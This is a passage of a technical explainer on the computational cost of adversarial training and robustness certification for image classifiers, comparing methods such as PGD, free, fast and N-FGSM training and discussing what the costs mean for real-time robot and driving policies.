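# The computational cost of adversarial training and certified robustness, and what it means for sequential decision models

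## What do adversarial training and certification compute, and how is their cost counted?

Adversarial training and robustness certification address the same weakness in neural networks. A network that accurately labels photographs or steers a robot will often give a wrong output when someone makes a small, carefully chosen change to its input. Adversarial training makes such changes harder to find by training the network on altered inputs. Certification proves that no change below a stated size can alter a trained network's output. Researchers developed both methods mainly on image classifiers, where response time matters little. Both require far more computation than ordinary training and use, which is hardest to accommodate when a model must act repeatedly under time limits, as a robot or vehicle controller does.

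### Adversarial examples and the perturbation bound

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, within a stated bound, so that a model gives a wrong output. The bound, written ε, is the largest alteration the attacker is assumed to make, measured by a rule called a norm. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, lists three common norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the input, so an attacker may change every pixel as long as none changes by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes. A value of ε means little without its norm, because the same alteration can have a very different size under each. If an input has 1,000 numbers and each changes by 0.01, the alteration measures 0.01 in ℓ∞, about 0.32 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1.

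*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes can do harm. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight, adds up the products and answers "cat" when the total is above zero. Every weight has size 0.1, some positive and some negative, and a picture scores 0.8. An attacker with ε = 0.01 in the ℓ∞ norm moves each input by 0.01 against the sign of its weight. Each move lowers the score by only 0.001, but together they lower it by 1, to −0.2, and the classifier no longer answers "cat". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift the score by about 0.03. In general, the attack lowers the score by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs, so the drop grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε.

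Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. That ε is large, but the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. In a deep network, the attacker cannot read the harmful direction from the weights, so they use the gradient, which is the rate at which the network's error changes with each input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes K smaller steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it.

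### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack and the defence into a single formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ is the network's weights, x is an input and y is its correct label. L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and E is an average over the data. S is the set of permitted alterations δ, for example all those with no entry larger than ε.

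The inner maximisation in the formula keeps the weights fixed and searches for the alteration to an input that increases the loss the most, as an attacker would. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered inputs. Ordinary training does only the outer minimisation, on unaltered inputs. The inner maximisation adds computation because each update to the weights makes the old adversarial examples out of date, so new ones must be found. With PGD, each of the K steps in that search needs its own forward and backward pass through the network.

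Nobody solves the inner maximization exactly for a deep network. The loss has many local peaks, and a search that follows the gradient may stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the worst case, though they acknowledged that a much higher isolated peak could still exist. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that people usually cut the inner search short, and that the resulting update to the weights can be misleading if the search ends well below the true maximum. Reducing computation in the inner search can therefore make training follow the formula less closely, and any method that does so needs to be tested for how far it falls short of the maximum.

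### Robustness measured and robustness proved

Researchers measure accuracy under attack by running a chosen attack on a test set and counting the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. A better attack may lower the count. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) shows that the choice of attack can change which training method looks more robust. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, a network trained with PGD kept 48.35% accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack and 44.33% under AutoAttack, a stronger ensemble of attacks. A network trained with SSAT, a single-step method that needs less computation, kept 52.40% and 38.33%. A claim that a method gives the same robustness for less computation is therefore only as reliable as the attack used to measure robustness.

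A certificate is a proof, either absolute or at a stated confidence, that no permitted alteration changes the output, so it does not depend on any particular attack. The certified radius is the size of alteration up to which the proof holds at a given input. Li and colleagues point out that attacks can overstate robustness, because they can miss adversarial examples that exist, while certification can understate it, because a proof can fail on an input that is in fact safe. If an attack breaks 400 of 1,000 test images and a proof succeeds for 450, the other 150 are undecided. The usual way to reduce that number is to spend more computation on the attack or the proof.

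Proofs of robustness come from two families of methods. A verifier is a program that works from the network's weights, typically by computing limits on what each layer can output over a region of inputs and splitting the problem up when those limits are too loose. Randomized smoothing only needs to run the network: it classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes the majority vote, and uses the winner's share to calculate a radius within which the vote cannot change, at a confidence of, say, 99.9%. This guarantee applies only to the vote, not to the underlying network's answer on the input without noise.

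### Policies, horizons and deadlines

A sequential decision model, or policy, maps an observed state to an action and does so again in each state that follows, whereas a classifier answers once. For example, the release notes for *openpilot 0.11*, driver-assistance software from the company comma that steers ordinary cars, describe a policy that is a small neural network with two seconds of camera frames as context. The frames are the state, and steering and acceleration are the action. A reward is a score for each step, such as a point for staying in lane and a penalty for braking hard. This reward is only an illustration, because the openpilot policy learns by imitating actions that a learned simulator produces. The horizon, H, is the number of steps over which someone runs or certifies the policy. At twenty actions a second, a ten-minute drive has a horizon of 12,000.

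*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines an attacker who can alter the policy's observation by up to ε at every step. The attacker does not change the environment directly, but a changed action leads to a different next state, which affects later steps. One might want to certify either that the action at a given state stays the same or that the total reward over H steps stays above some value.

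The single-step version is close to certifying a classifier. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) give the example of proving that, when a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, no sensor reading within the bound makes its policy choose "forward". Existing verifiers can check this without a model of the surroundings. But they warn that a policy robust at each individual step can still lead to a collision, because small errors compound over a long run.

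The control period, T, is the time between two successive actions, and it sets the deadline for any computation that must come before an action. The robot in *CT-VAM* (2026) runs at 20 Hz, a period of 50 ms. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) discusses a robot model that targets 50 Hz, a period of 20 ms.

Many robots give the model more time to compute by having it produce a chunk of several future actions at once, then compute the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. In CT-VAM, each chunk has four actions of 50 ms, which leaves 200 ms between chunks. *Physical AI* (2026) cautions that a robot receiving 50 commands a second is not necessarily making 50 new decisions. The drawback of chunking is that some actions are based on older observations.

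### Four costs that are easy to confuse

The natural unit for measuring computation is the pass. A forward pass evaluates the network once, and a backward pass computes gradients through it. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, count one backward pass as two forward passes. This lets them add up training and certification in a single unit that, unlike seconds or joules, does not depend on the hardware.

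Training happens once per model, and again whenever someone retrains it. Pan and Yao record training time as total GPU time, alongside peak memory. After training, an adversarially trained network takes no more computation to run than an ordinary network of the same size. But Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered inputs, and a larger network is slower at every decision.

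Certification before deployment is done once per model or per test set. Even a very large computation can be tolerable, because it can run overnight on many machines. Park and colleagues estimate that certifying the 50,000 images of a standard test set by randomized smoothing takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, at about 110 seconds an image on one older graphics card. The results apply only to those images, so they give no guarantee for any particular image the model receives after deployment.

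Certification during operation does give that guarantee, but the computation must be repeated at every decision. Taking 110 seconds is acceptable in an overnight run, but during operation it would span 2,200 control periods of 50 ms. Calling a method "practical" therefore means very little without specifying whether it must finish overnight or within a control period.

Some of the recurring computation can be done before deployment. RRISE, the method of Park and colleagues, trains a second network to predict the outcome of the smoothing vote, so that a new certificate takes one forward pass instead of 10,000. Including this preparation, RRISE uses less computation than smoothing with the full number of samples after roughly 50,000 to 100,000 certified inputs. A controller certifying twenty decisions a second would reach 100,000 in under an hour and a half. But the tests covered only image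 classification, and the guarantee assumes that inputs in operation resemble those used for calibration. This assumption is harder to meet for a policy, because its actions affect what it observes next.

Energy is power multiplied by time, so looking at either one alone can mislead. *Fulcrum* (2025), a study of edge devices (hardware that runs a model where the data is produced, with tight limits on power and memory), reports one round of training for ResNet, an image network, at two power settings. The fast setting took 3.1 minutes at 51.1 watts, or about 9.5 kilojoules. The low-power setting took 25.6 minutes at 14.7 watts, or about 22.6 kilojoules, which is more than twice the energy at less than a third of the power.

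When power varies during a run, the usual way to calculate energy is to sample the power at short intervals, multiply each reading by the length of the interval, and add up the results. *Real-Time Sensing of Inaccessible Physical Fields* (2026) samples the power of a whole circuit board about every 20 ms, and notes that the result is not directly equivalent to data-centre figures that cover only the GPU.

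### An illustrative 50 ms controller

A hypothetical controller gives a fixed reference for comparing how much computation different methods need. It makes a new decision every 50 ms, and its hardware needs 0.05 ms per forward pass when passes are batched (many inputs processed together). At most 1,000 passes therefore fit in one control period, and fewer in practice, because reading the sensors and choosing the action also take time.

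The assumed speed is optimistic but not absurd. NVIDIA's *Jetson Benchmarks* reports that the Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer built for robots and other edge uses, processes 6,424 images a second with ResNet in batches, or about 0.16 ms an image. The illustrative network would have to take about a third of that time. Other results are slower. In *Fulcrum*, for example, MobileNet, a lightweight image network, takes 54 ms for a batch of 32, or 1.7 ms an image.

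Batching also helps only when the passes do not depend on one another. A ResNet takes 0.64 ms to process a single image on the Jetson, four times the average time per image in a batch. Randomized smoothing can batch its noisy copies because they are independent. The steps of a PGD attack on one observation have to run in sequence, because each starts where the last one ended, and many fewer than 1,000 of them would fit.

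Large robot models have no such spare time. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) reports 50.65 ms for a single action on the same Jetson computer, slightly longer than the whole period. *Beyond LLM Serving* (2026) measured between 304 and 2,603 ms per inference there for current robot policies, although each inference produces a chunk of actions.

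## Why does adversarial training take several times longer than ordinary training?

In adversarial training, every update to the weights comes after an attack on the network, and the attack usually takes more computation than the update. With PGD, a training step starts with a batch of perhaps 128 inputs and adds a small random alteration to each. The program then runs K rounds of the attack, and only after the last one does it compute the loss on the finished adversarial examples and adjust the weights. Each round takes a forward and a backward pass and follows the rule

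δₜ₊₁ = Π( δₜ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δₜ, y)) )

Here δₜ is the alteration after t rounds, α is the step size, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. "Sign" keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative. Π projects the alteration back into the permitted region, which in the ℓ∞ norm means clipping each entry to the range from −ε to ε.

Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, use standard CIFAR-10 settings of ten rounds, ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the attacker moves each value by 2 in each round and must keep it within 8 of the original. A pixel that starts unaltered and keeps moving in the same direction reaches its limit in four rounds. The other six rounds are still useful because each pixel's effect depends on the rest, so some pixels reverse direction as others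 move.

Gupta and colleagues also showed how far adversarial examples go out of date during training. They tested a finished WideResNet, a common image network, on examples made against its own earlier versions. It classified those from the early epochs almost as accurately as unaltered images. (An epoch is one pass through the training set.)

Using fewer rounds also makes the model less robust. In *You Only Propagate Once*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 39.18% with three rounds, 43.85% with five and 47.04% with ten. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used a much larger ε, and accuracy rose from 42.39% with five rounds to 96.56% with 40. *Fast is better than free* (2020) describes a single-step method that trains a robust CIFAR-10 classifier in six minutes, but ten rounds are still a common choice.

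### Counting the overhead

An ordinary training step has one forward pass and one backward pass. Adversarial training adds another pair for each of the K rounds used to construct the adversarial examples, so *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that it takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, or 11 times as much for ten rounds.

That count is a little too high, because a backward pass during the attack has less to do. A full backward pass computes two things at each layer: how the loss changes with the layer's input, and how it changes with the layer's weights. Each takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. The attack needs only the first, since it leaves the weights alone. If a forward pass, an input gradient and a weight gradient each cost one unit, an ordinary step costs 3 units and each round of the attack costs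 2. The ratio is then

(2K + 3) / 3 = 1 + 2K/3

which is 5.7 for seven rounds and 7.7 for ten. K + 1 is the right count for a program that also computes the weight gradients during the attack and throws them away.

The choice of loss also affects the ratio. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate that a training step with a ten-round attack takes 9 times as much computation as an ordinary step when the loss is TRADES, which also penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the unaltered and altered versions of an image. The attack takes 20 units, plus 1 for a forward pass on the unaltered image. The loss then requires two more forward passes and a backward pass through both versions, which adds 6. The total is 27 units, compared with 3 for an ordinary step.

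### Measured training times

Measured ratios vary more than the formula suggests. All the networks in the table below are image classifiers, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, ran the same training on two GPUs and on eight.

| Source | Network and data | K | Ordinary | Adversarial | Measured ratio | 1 + 2K/3 |
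|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.1 h | 6.8 h | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Gupta and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.2 h | 14.7 h | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | WideResNet-32-10, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 13.5 h | 34.2 h | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | WideResNet-32-10, CIFAR-100 | 7 | 13.5 h | 86.0 h | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Goodwin and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, two GPUs | 7 | 1.2 h | 9.1 h | 7.4 | 5.7 |
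| Goodwin and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10, eight GPUs | 7 | 0.7 h | 3.0 h | about 4 | 5.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | WideResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3.9 h | 45.2 h | 11.6 | 7.7 |

Gupta and colleagues made the cleanest comparison, because they used the same hardware, settings and 155 epochs for every run. Their ratios fall below 7.7, probably because some work, such as loading images, takes the same time in both kinds of training. That work would explain the whole gap if it took 29% as long as the ordinary computation for ResNet-50 and 17% as long for the WideResNet. The share should be smaller for the slower network, as it is here, but these percentages are inferred from the totals.

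Running operations on a GPU can also add fixed overheads. Zhan, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU*, found that with a small ResNet-18 on four powerful GPUs, attacking six batches at once took about as long as attacking one. Most of the time went on overheads such as launching operations and allocating memory. They write the ratio of attack time to update time as (K + c₁)/(1 + c₂) rather than K, where c₁ and c₂ are fixed overheads.

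In the results from Shafahi and colleagues, training time rises almost exactly linearly with the number of rounds. Each extra round adds 621 minutes to an ordinary run of 811, so a round takes 0.77 times as long as an ordinary step, compared with 0.67 under the formula and 1 under the K + 1 rule. In the tests by Goodwin and colleagues, the ratio fell when they added GPUs, probably because the GPUs have to exchange weight gradients at every update but can each attack their own share of the images without waiting for the others.

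The ratio of 11.6 looks too high, since it exceeds even K + 1. Zhang and colleagues' times for three, five and ten rounds imply that each round takes about 226 minutes and that a run with no attack would take about 457 minutes. Their ordinary run took 233 minutes, so it probably involved less computation, for example because it ran for fewer epochs. Measured against 457 minutes, a ten-round run takes 5.9 times as long, which is close to the figures from Gupta and colleagues. Zhan and colleagues still repeat the original comparison, 45.22 hours against 3.88, to illustrate how slow adversarial training is.

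### Larger networks and more data

These ratios compare training runs that use the same network and the same number of images. In practice, people who want a robust network also make it larger and train it for longer, which multiplies the computation again.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) gives times for ten-round training on two networks. ResNet-18 took 1.23 hours and reached 45.97% accuracy under AutoAttack. WideResNet-28-10 took 8.49 hours, about seven times as long, and reached 51.27%, about five percentage points higher.

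Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) scaled up training further in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. A forward pass takes 10.5 billion arithmetic operations in WideResNet-28-10 and 77.6 billion in WideResNet-70-16, the largest network they tested. They also trained some networks for 400 epochs instead of 100. Together, these two changes multiply the computation by about 30. One large run of this kind takes more than 16 days on four V100 GPUs, so they did not repeat runs to estimate random variation.

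CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the best methods add synthetic ones from an image generator. Debenedetti and colleagues consider the compute needed to generate them negligible, partly because many training runs can share the same images. Most of the compute goes to attacking each image during training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million samples, equivalent to 10,000 passes through the original training set.

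One estimate of the total number of operations needed to train a WideResNet with TRADES is 7,822 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The usual estimate for language models is 6 × N × D, with D counted in tokens (pieces of text). Most of the difference comes from the type of network. A WideResNet applies each weight at many positions in an image, so a forward pass takes about 290 operations per weight, compared with about 2 per weight for each token in a language model. A TRADES step takes as much computation as 27 forward passes, and 290 × 27 is roughly 7,822.

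### How much robustness does more computation buy?

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts performance from quantities such as network size and computation. Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 networks and fitted

accuracy = 50.86 × (operations)^0.01

where accuracy is the percentage correct under AutoAttack. The constant depends on the unit for counting operations, but the exponent does not. With an exponent of 0.01, ten times as much computation would raise accuracy from 60% to only 61.4%.

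Later results suggest that the formula is too pessimistic. The largest training setup in that study used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, at 27 units per image, and reached 59.92%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% with about 25 to 35 times as much computation. The formula would have required about a billion times as much, or a million times if its exponent was as high as 0.015 before rounding. It describes training with at most a million synthetic images, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that accuracy rose faster with computation when they added synthetic data. They also had trouble reproducing earlier work, reaching 59.92% with a setup whose published result was 63.58%.

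Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a law with separate terms for the network and the data:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

A, B, α and β are fitted constants (this α is not the step size), and E is the loss that remains however large the network and dataset become. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. Under this law, N and D should grow at about the same rate if the images are good, but extra images help less if they are poor, so more of the compute should go to the network.

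By this law, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount on a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, trained it on more images, and gained almost a percentage point. The law also predicts that halving a network from its most efficient size adds only about 10% to the training computation needed to reach the same loss. That is worthwhile for a controller, because the smaller network saves computation at every decision.

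In the long run, accuracy under attack is predicted to level off near 90%, and matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs current in 2024. The record run used a little over 10²¹ operations, so this estimate extrapolates almost a billionfold and the exact figure is not very reliable. Still, adding more compute looks hopeless with current methods. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also points to research in which larger language models were not consistently more robust.

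Part of the 90% ceiling may come from the test itself. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best network. With help from GPT-4's answers, they judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labeled object, and some of these looked like a different object. Without those 727 images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three people from one team are a small sample, but mistakes on images that people can't recognize either should hardly count against the network.

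RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks this network first for CIFAR-10. The second entry is the same network with an operation added after training. It scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but a different attack lowers its score to 73.10%.

### Adversarial training of policies

All the times above come from classifiers. For a policy, the overhead depends heavily on how much of the training time goes on simulation. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error from rewards, usually in a simulator. Training alternates between running the policy to collect experience and using that experience to update the network. Suppose a share s of ordinary training time goes on collecting experience, and the attacks happen only during updates. The ratio becomes

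s + (1 − s)(1 + 2K/3)

With ten attack rounds, adversarial training takes 2.3 times as long as ordinary training if data collection accounts for 80% of ordinary training time, and 6.3 times as long if it accounts for 20%. A slow simulator therefore makes the relative increase smaller, even though the attack adds the same amount of computation.

The ratio of adversarial to ordinary training time rises if the policy is also attacked while it collects experience. Choosing an action normally takes one forward pass. A ten-round attack on the observation adds a forward and a backward pass per round, bringing the total to 21 passes, and the simulator has to wait for the action before its next step.

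The training data also change with the policy. A classifier's training images stay the same however badly it performs, but an attack that makes a car drift left leads it into states it might otherwise never have reached. Each update can therefore make both the old attacks and the old experience less relevant. If robust training needed, for illustration, three times as many simulated steps and updates, the ratio of 2.3 would become about 7. The real factor could differ greatly between tasks.

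It is also less clear what the attack should maximise. An attack on a classifier raises the error on a known label. The simplest substitute for a policy is to push its action as far as possible from the one it would otherwise choose, which PGD can do one step at a time. But the largest change in action is not always the most harmful. Swerving on an empty road may do no harm, while a slight delay in braking may cause a crash ten steps later. Finding the attack that most reduces total reward is a sequential decision problem, so one approach is to train a second policy as the attacker, which takes additional simulator time.

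Many control policies are also small, and Zhan and colleagues found that fixed overheads account for most of the attack time when a small network runs on a powerful GPU. In that case, the number of arithmetic operations may be a poor predictor of training time.

### The cost of testing with long attacks

Measuring a network's robustness after training usually requires a much longer attack than the ones used in training. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) cites a long-standing recommendation of at least 1,000 PGD steps per image. According to the paper, one such test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, takes as many forward and backward passes as 100 epochs of training.

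This comparison overstates the computation in the actual test. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so 100 epochs of ordinary training require 128 million pairs of forward and backward passes. The test attacked 50,000 images for 1,000 steps each, which took 50 million pairs, the same number as about 39 epochs. The attack does not need weight gradients, so the amount of arithmetic is closer to that of 26 epochs. The whole test is equivalent to only about three and a half epochs of adversarial training with ten-round PGD.

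The number of steps a PGD attack takes depends on the network. The attack can stop as soon as it succeeds, and for most of the networks Doldo and colleagues tested, the median successful attack took only three steps. Images that resist the attack use all 1,000 steps, so a more robust network takes longer to test. Doldo and colleagues shorten the test by checking whether PGD has returned to an alteration it has already tried. With a fixed step size, PGD would then repeat the same path, so the program can stop without changing the result. This check removed about 90% of the steps for four of five ImageNet networks and 42% for the fifth, but less than 2% for two of four CIFAR-100 networks.

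Researchers often use shorter attacks to monitor robustness during training. Debenedetti and colleagues found that AutoAttack took too much compute for this, so they ran 40 steps of PGD on part of the test set. Bartoldson and colleagues also used 40 steps to fit their scaling laws, and note that this gives accuracies about one percentage point higher than AutoAttack does.

Testing a policy can take far longer, because the attack has to start again at every step. In a ten-minute drive of 12,000 steps, running 1,000 rounds of PGD at each step would require 12 million pairs of forward and backward passes. The pairs within a single drive have to run one after another, because each round of PGD depends on the round before it and each step of the drive depends on the step before it. At 1 ms a pair, testing the drive would take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

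## How far can the cost of adversarial training be cut without losing robustness?

Most of the extra computation in adversarial training goes into the attack, so nearly all attempts to speed up training change the attack. Some methods take fewer steps, some get two gradients from one backward pass, some attack during only part of training, and others attack several batches at once on the same GPU. On small images, the best methods now come within about half a percentage point of PGD training's robust accuracy while taking about 40% as long to train. But several of the faster methods can fail suddenly during training, and most fall further behind PGD as ε grows.

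In the units of the previous section, an ordinary training step costs 3 and a step with ten-round PGD costs 23.

### Reusing gradients: "free" training

The backward pass used to update the weights already runs from the loss to the first layer, so it can also compute the input gradient with almost no extra computation. Shafahi and colleagues used this in "free" adversarial training. The program adds the current alteration to a batch and runs one forward and one backward pass. It uses the weight gradient to update the network and the input gradient to move the alteration by ε, clipping the result to the permitted region. It does this m times on the same batch, so the alteration gets m steps, although the network changes between them. The next batch starts from the last alteration.

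Each replay takes 3 units of computation, the same as an ordinary step. Shafahi and colleagues divided the number of epochs by m to keep the total the same as in ordinary training. With m = 8, a nominal 200 epochs become 25 passes through the data.

On CIFAR-10, with a WideResNet and ε = 8/255, ordinary training took 780 minutes and free training with eight replays took 785. The free network kept 46.33% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with ten random restarts, compared with 45.53% for seven-step PGD training, which took 5,418 minutes. Accuracy on unaltered images was slightly lower with free training, at 85.96% against 87.25% for PGD training. With two replays, accuracy under attack was only 33.41%, and ten replays were no better than eight.

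Researchers still use the method. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which studies robust models as a source of attacks on other models, uses it to train its robust networks.

### One step from a random start: "fast" training

*Fast is better than free* returned to FGSM but started it from a random point. For each image, the program draws a random alteration within the permitted region, computes one gradient there, moves every pixel by 1.25ε and clips the total alteration to ε. It then updates the weights on the result. The attack takes 2 units of computation and the update takes 3, so a step takes 5 units, or 1.67 times as much as an ordinary step. The paper counts it as two ordinary steps.

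On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, a network trained with FGSM from the unaltered image had 0% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack. Starting from a random point raised this to 44.01%, and lengthening the step from ε to 1.25ε raised it further to 46.06%. A step of 2ε brought it back to 0%.

In 2020, "Fast Is Better Than Free" used a single-step attack to train a CIFAR-10 classifier to 45% accuracy under PGD in just over six minutes on one consumer GPU. On the same hardware, the original code for free training took 674 minutes and the original seven-round PGD code took 4,966. Most of the speedup came from a smaller network, 16-bit arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls, which let training finish in far fewer epochs. With the same changes, seven-round PGD and free training each reached 45% in 17.5 minutes. Compared with the original PGD code, these changes therefore made training about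 280 times faster, and the single-step attack made it about 2.8 times faster again.

Comparing the methods at a 45% target also obscures a difference in robustness. With longer training, PGD reached 50.69% in 69 minutes, while the single-step method reached 46.06% in 12 minutes. The paper concludes that the two are equally effective based on an older PGD result of 45.80%.

On ImageNet, single-step training took 12 hours on four GPUs, compared with 52 hours for free training. The single-step networks were about as accurate under attack at ε = 2/255 (43.43% versus 43.28%), slightly less accurate at 4/255 (30.18% versus 31.08%), and three to five percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

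The PGD attacks used for testing could have missed some adversarial examples, so the team also ran an exact verifier on small MNIST networks. It proved 96.8% of test images robust at ε = 0.1 after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. The verifier was too slow for larger networks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The 0% results above come from a failure that *Fast is better than free* named catastrophic overfitting. During single-step training, a network gains some real robustness, then loses all of it against multi-step attacks, often within one epoch. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, observed this in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while its accuracy under FGSM, the attack used in training, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Measuring only FGSM accuracy would therefore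 have hidden the failure.

To detect the failure, the program runs a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images at the end of each epoch and checks whether accuracy has collapsed. An epoch of CIFAR-10 has 391 batches of 128 images, so the check adds about half a percent to the computation. If the network has collapsed, the developer can go back to the weights from before the collapse, but those weights come from an unfinished run. For FGSM without a random start, going back to them gave 38.86% accuracy under PGD but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from about 85% to 71%.

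The cause seems to be that FGSM's single step finds the worst alteration only if the loss is roughly linear in the permitted region, meaning that the gradient stays nearly the same throughout it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly altered copy. A value of 1 means that the gradients point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated. During the collapse, this value fell from 0.95 to 0.05. After that, FGSM no longer finds harmful alterations, so training on its examples gives no protection from attacks that do.

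Researchers have disagreed about why a random start helps. *Fast is better than free* suggested that it makes the training examples more varied, because FGSM from the unaltered image moves every pixel by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ten-round PGD training and forcing every pixel to move by exactly ε. The network reached 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD, so variety can't be essential.

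They argued instead that a random start followed by clipping helps because it makes the average change to the input smaller, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. At ε = 8/255, the typical change per pixel falls to about 7/255. When they trained using plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start, robust accuracy was 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with one.

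Size can't be the whole explanation either, because N-FGSM, described below, uses larger alterations and collapses less. The evidence that loss of linearity is the cause is stronger. In a tiny network with four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the collapse to one filter that had become an edge detector and was amplifying noise. Setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They found no such filter in deep networks, but showed that keeping the gradients aligned prevents the collapse.

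### Preventing the collapse with GradAlign and N-FGSM

GradAlign, the method Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed, adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · (1 − cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)))

Here η is a random alteration within the permitted region, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way. It slows training because it contains gradients, so computing how it changes with the weights requires differentiating through a backward pass. Training takes about three times as long as with FGSM.

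*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) introduced N-FGSM, which avoids that extra computation. N-FGSM adds random noise of up to 2ε to each pixel, computes the gradient at the noisy image and takes a full step of ε from there. It does not clip the result, because clipping can undo much of the FGSM step. At ε = 8/255, a pixel can therefore end up 24/255 away from its original value. Drawing the noise takes almost no computation, so a step still takes 5 units. The loss around an image stayed smooth, much as it did with GradAlign, so strong noise seems to keep the loss close to linear without an explicit penalty.

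De Jorge and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method at several values of ε. The table gives accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

| Training method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 10/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 79.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 78.6% | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Free | 74.3% | 46.0% | 39.9% | 0.0% |
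| GradAlign | 79.2% | 48.1% | 40.8% | 26.6% |
| N-FGSM | 79.4% | 48.1% | 41.6% | 27.7% |
| PGD, ten rounds | 79.5% | 51.3% | 45.0% | 32.2% |

At ε = 2/255, plain FGSM is as good as PGD. N-FGSM is 3.2 percentage points behind PGD at 8/255 and 4.6 points behind at 16/255. De Jorge and colleagues think this gap is partly because the region to search grows quickly with ε, and PGD explores it more thoroughly. Adding a second step does not reliably close the gap. Training with two-step PGD averaged only 9.6% robust accuracy at 16/255, with very large differences between runs.

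The gap also depends on the dataset. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, N-FGSM reached 45.6% at 8/255 while PGD reached 54.0%. At 12/255, N-FGSM needed extra noise to reach 26.1%, while PGD reached 37.7%.

ImageNet results at 6/255 contradict each other. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that FGSM collapsed with a random start (0.1%) but not without one (20.6%). De Jorge and colleagues found the opposite, with 16.5% with a random start and 0.08% without one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that ImageNet runs take too much computation to repeat many times, so chance may explain some of the disagreement. Either way, it is hard to predict which bound is safe on a new dataset, so the PGD check is worth running even with a method meant to prevent collapse.

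### Starting with ordinary training

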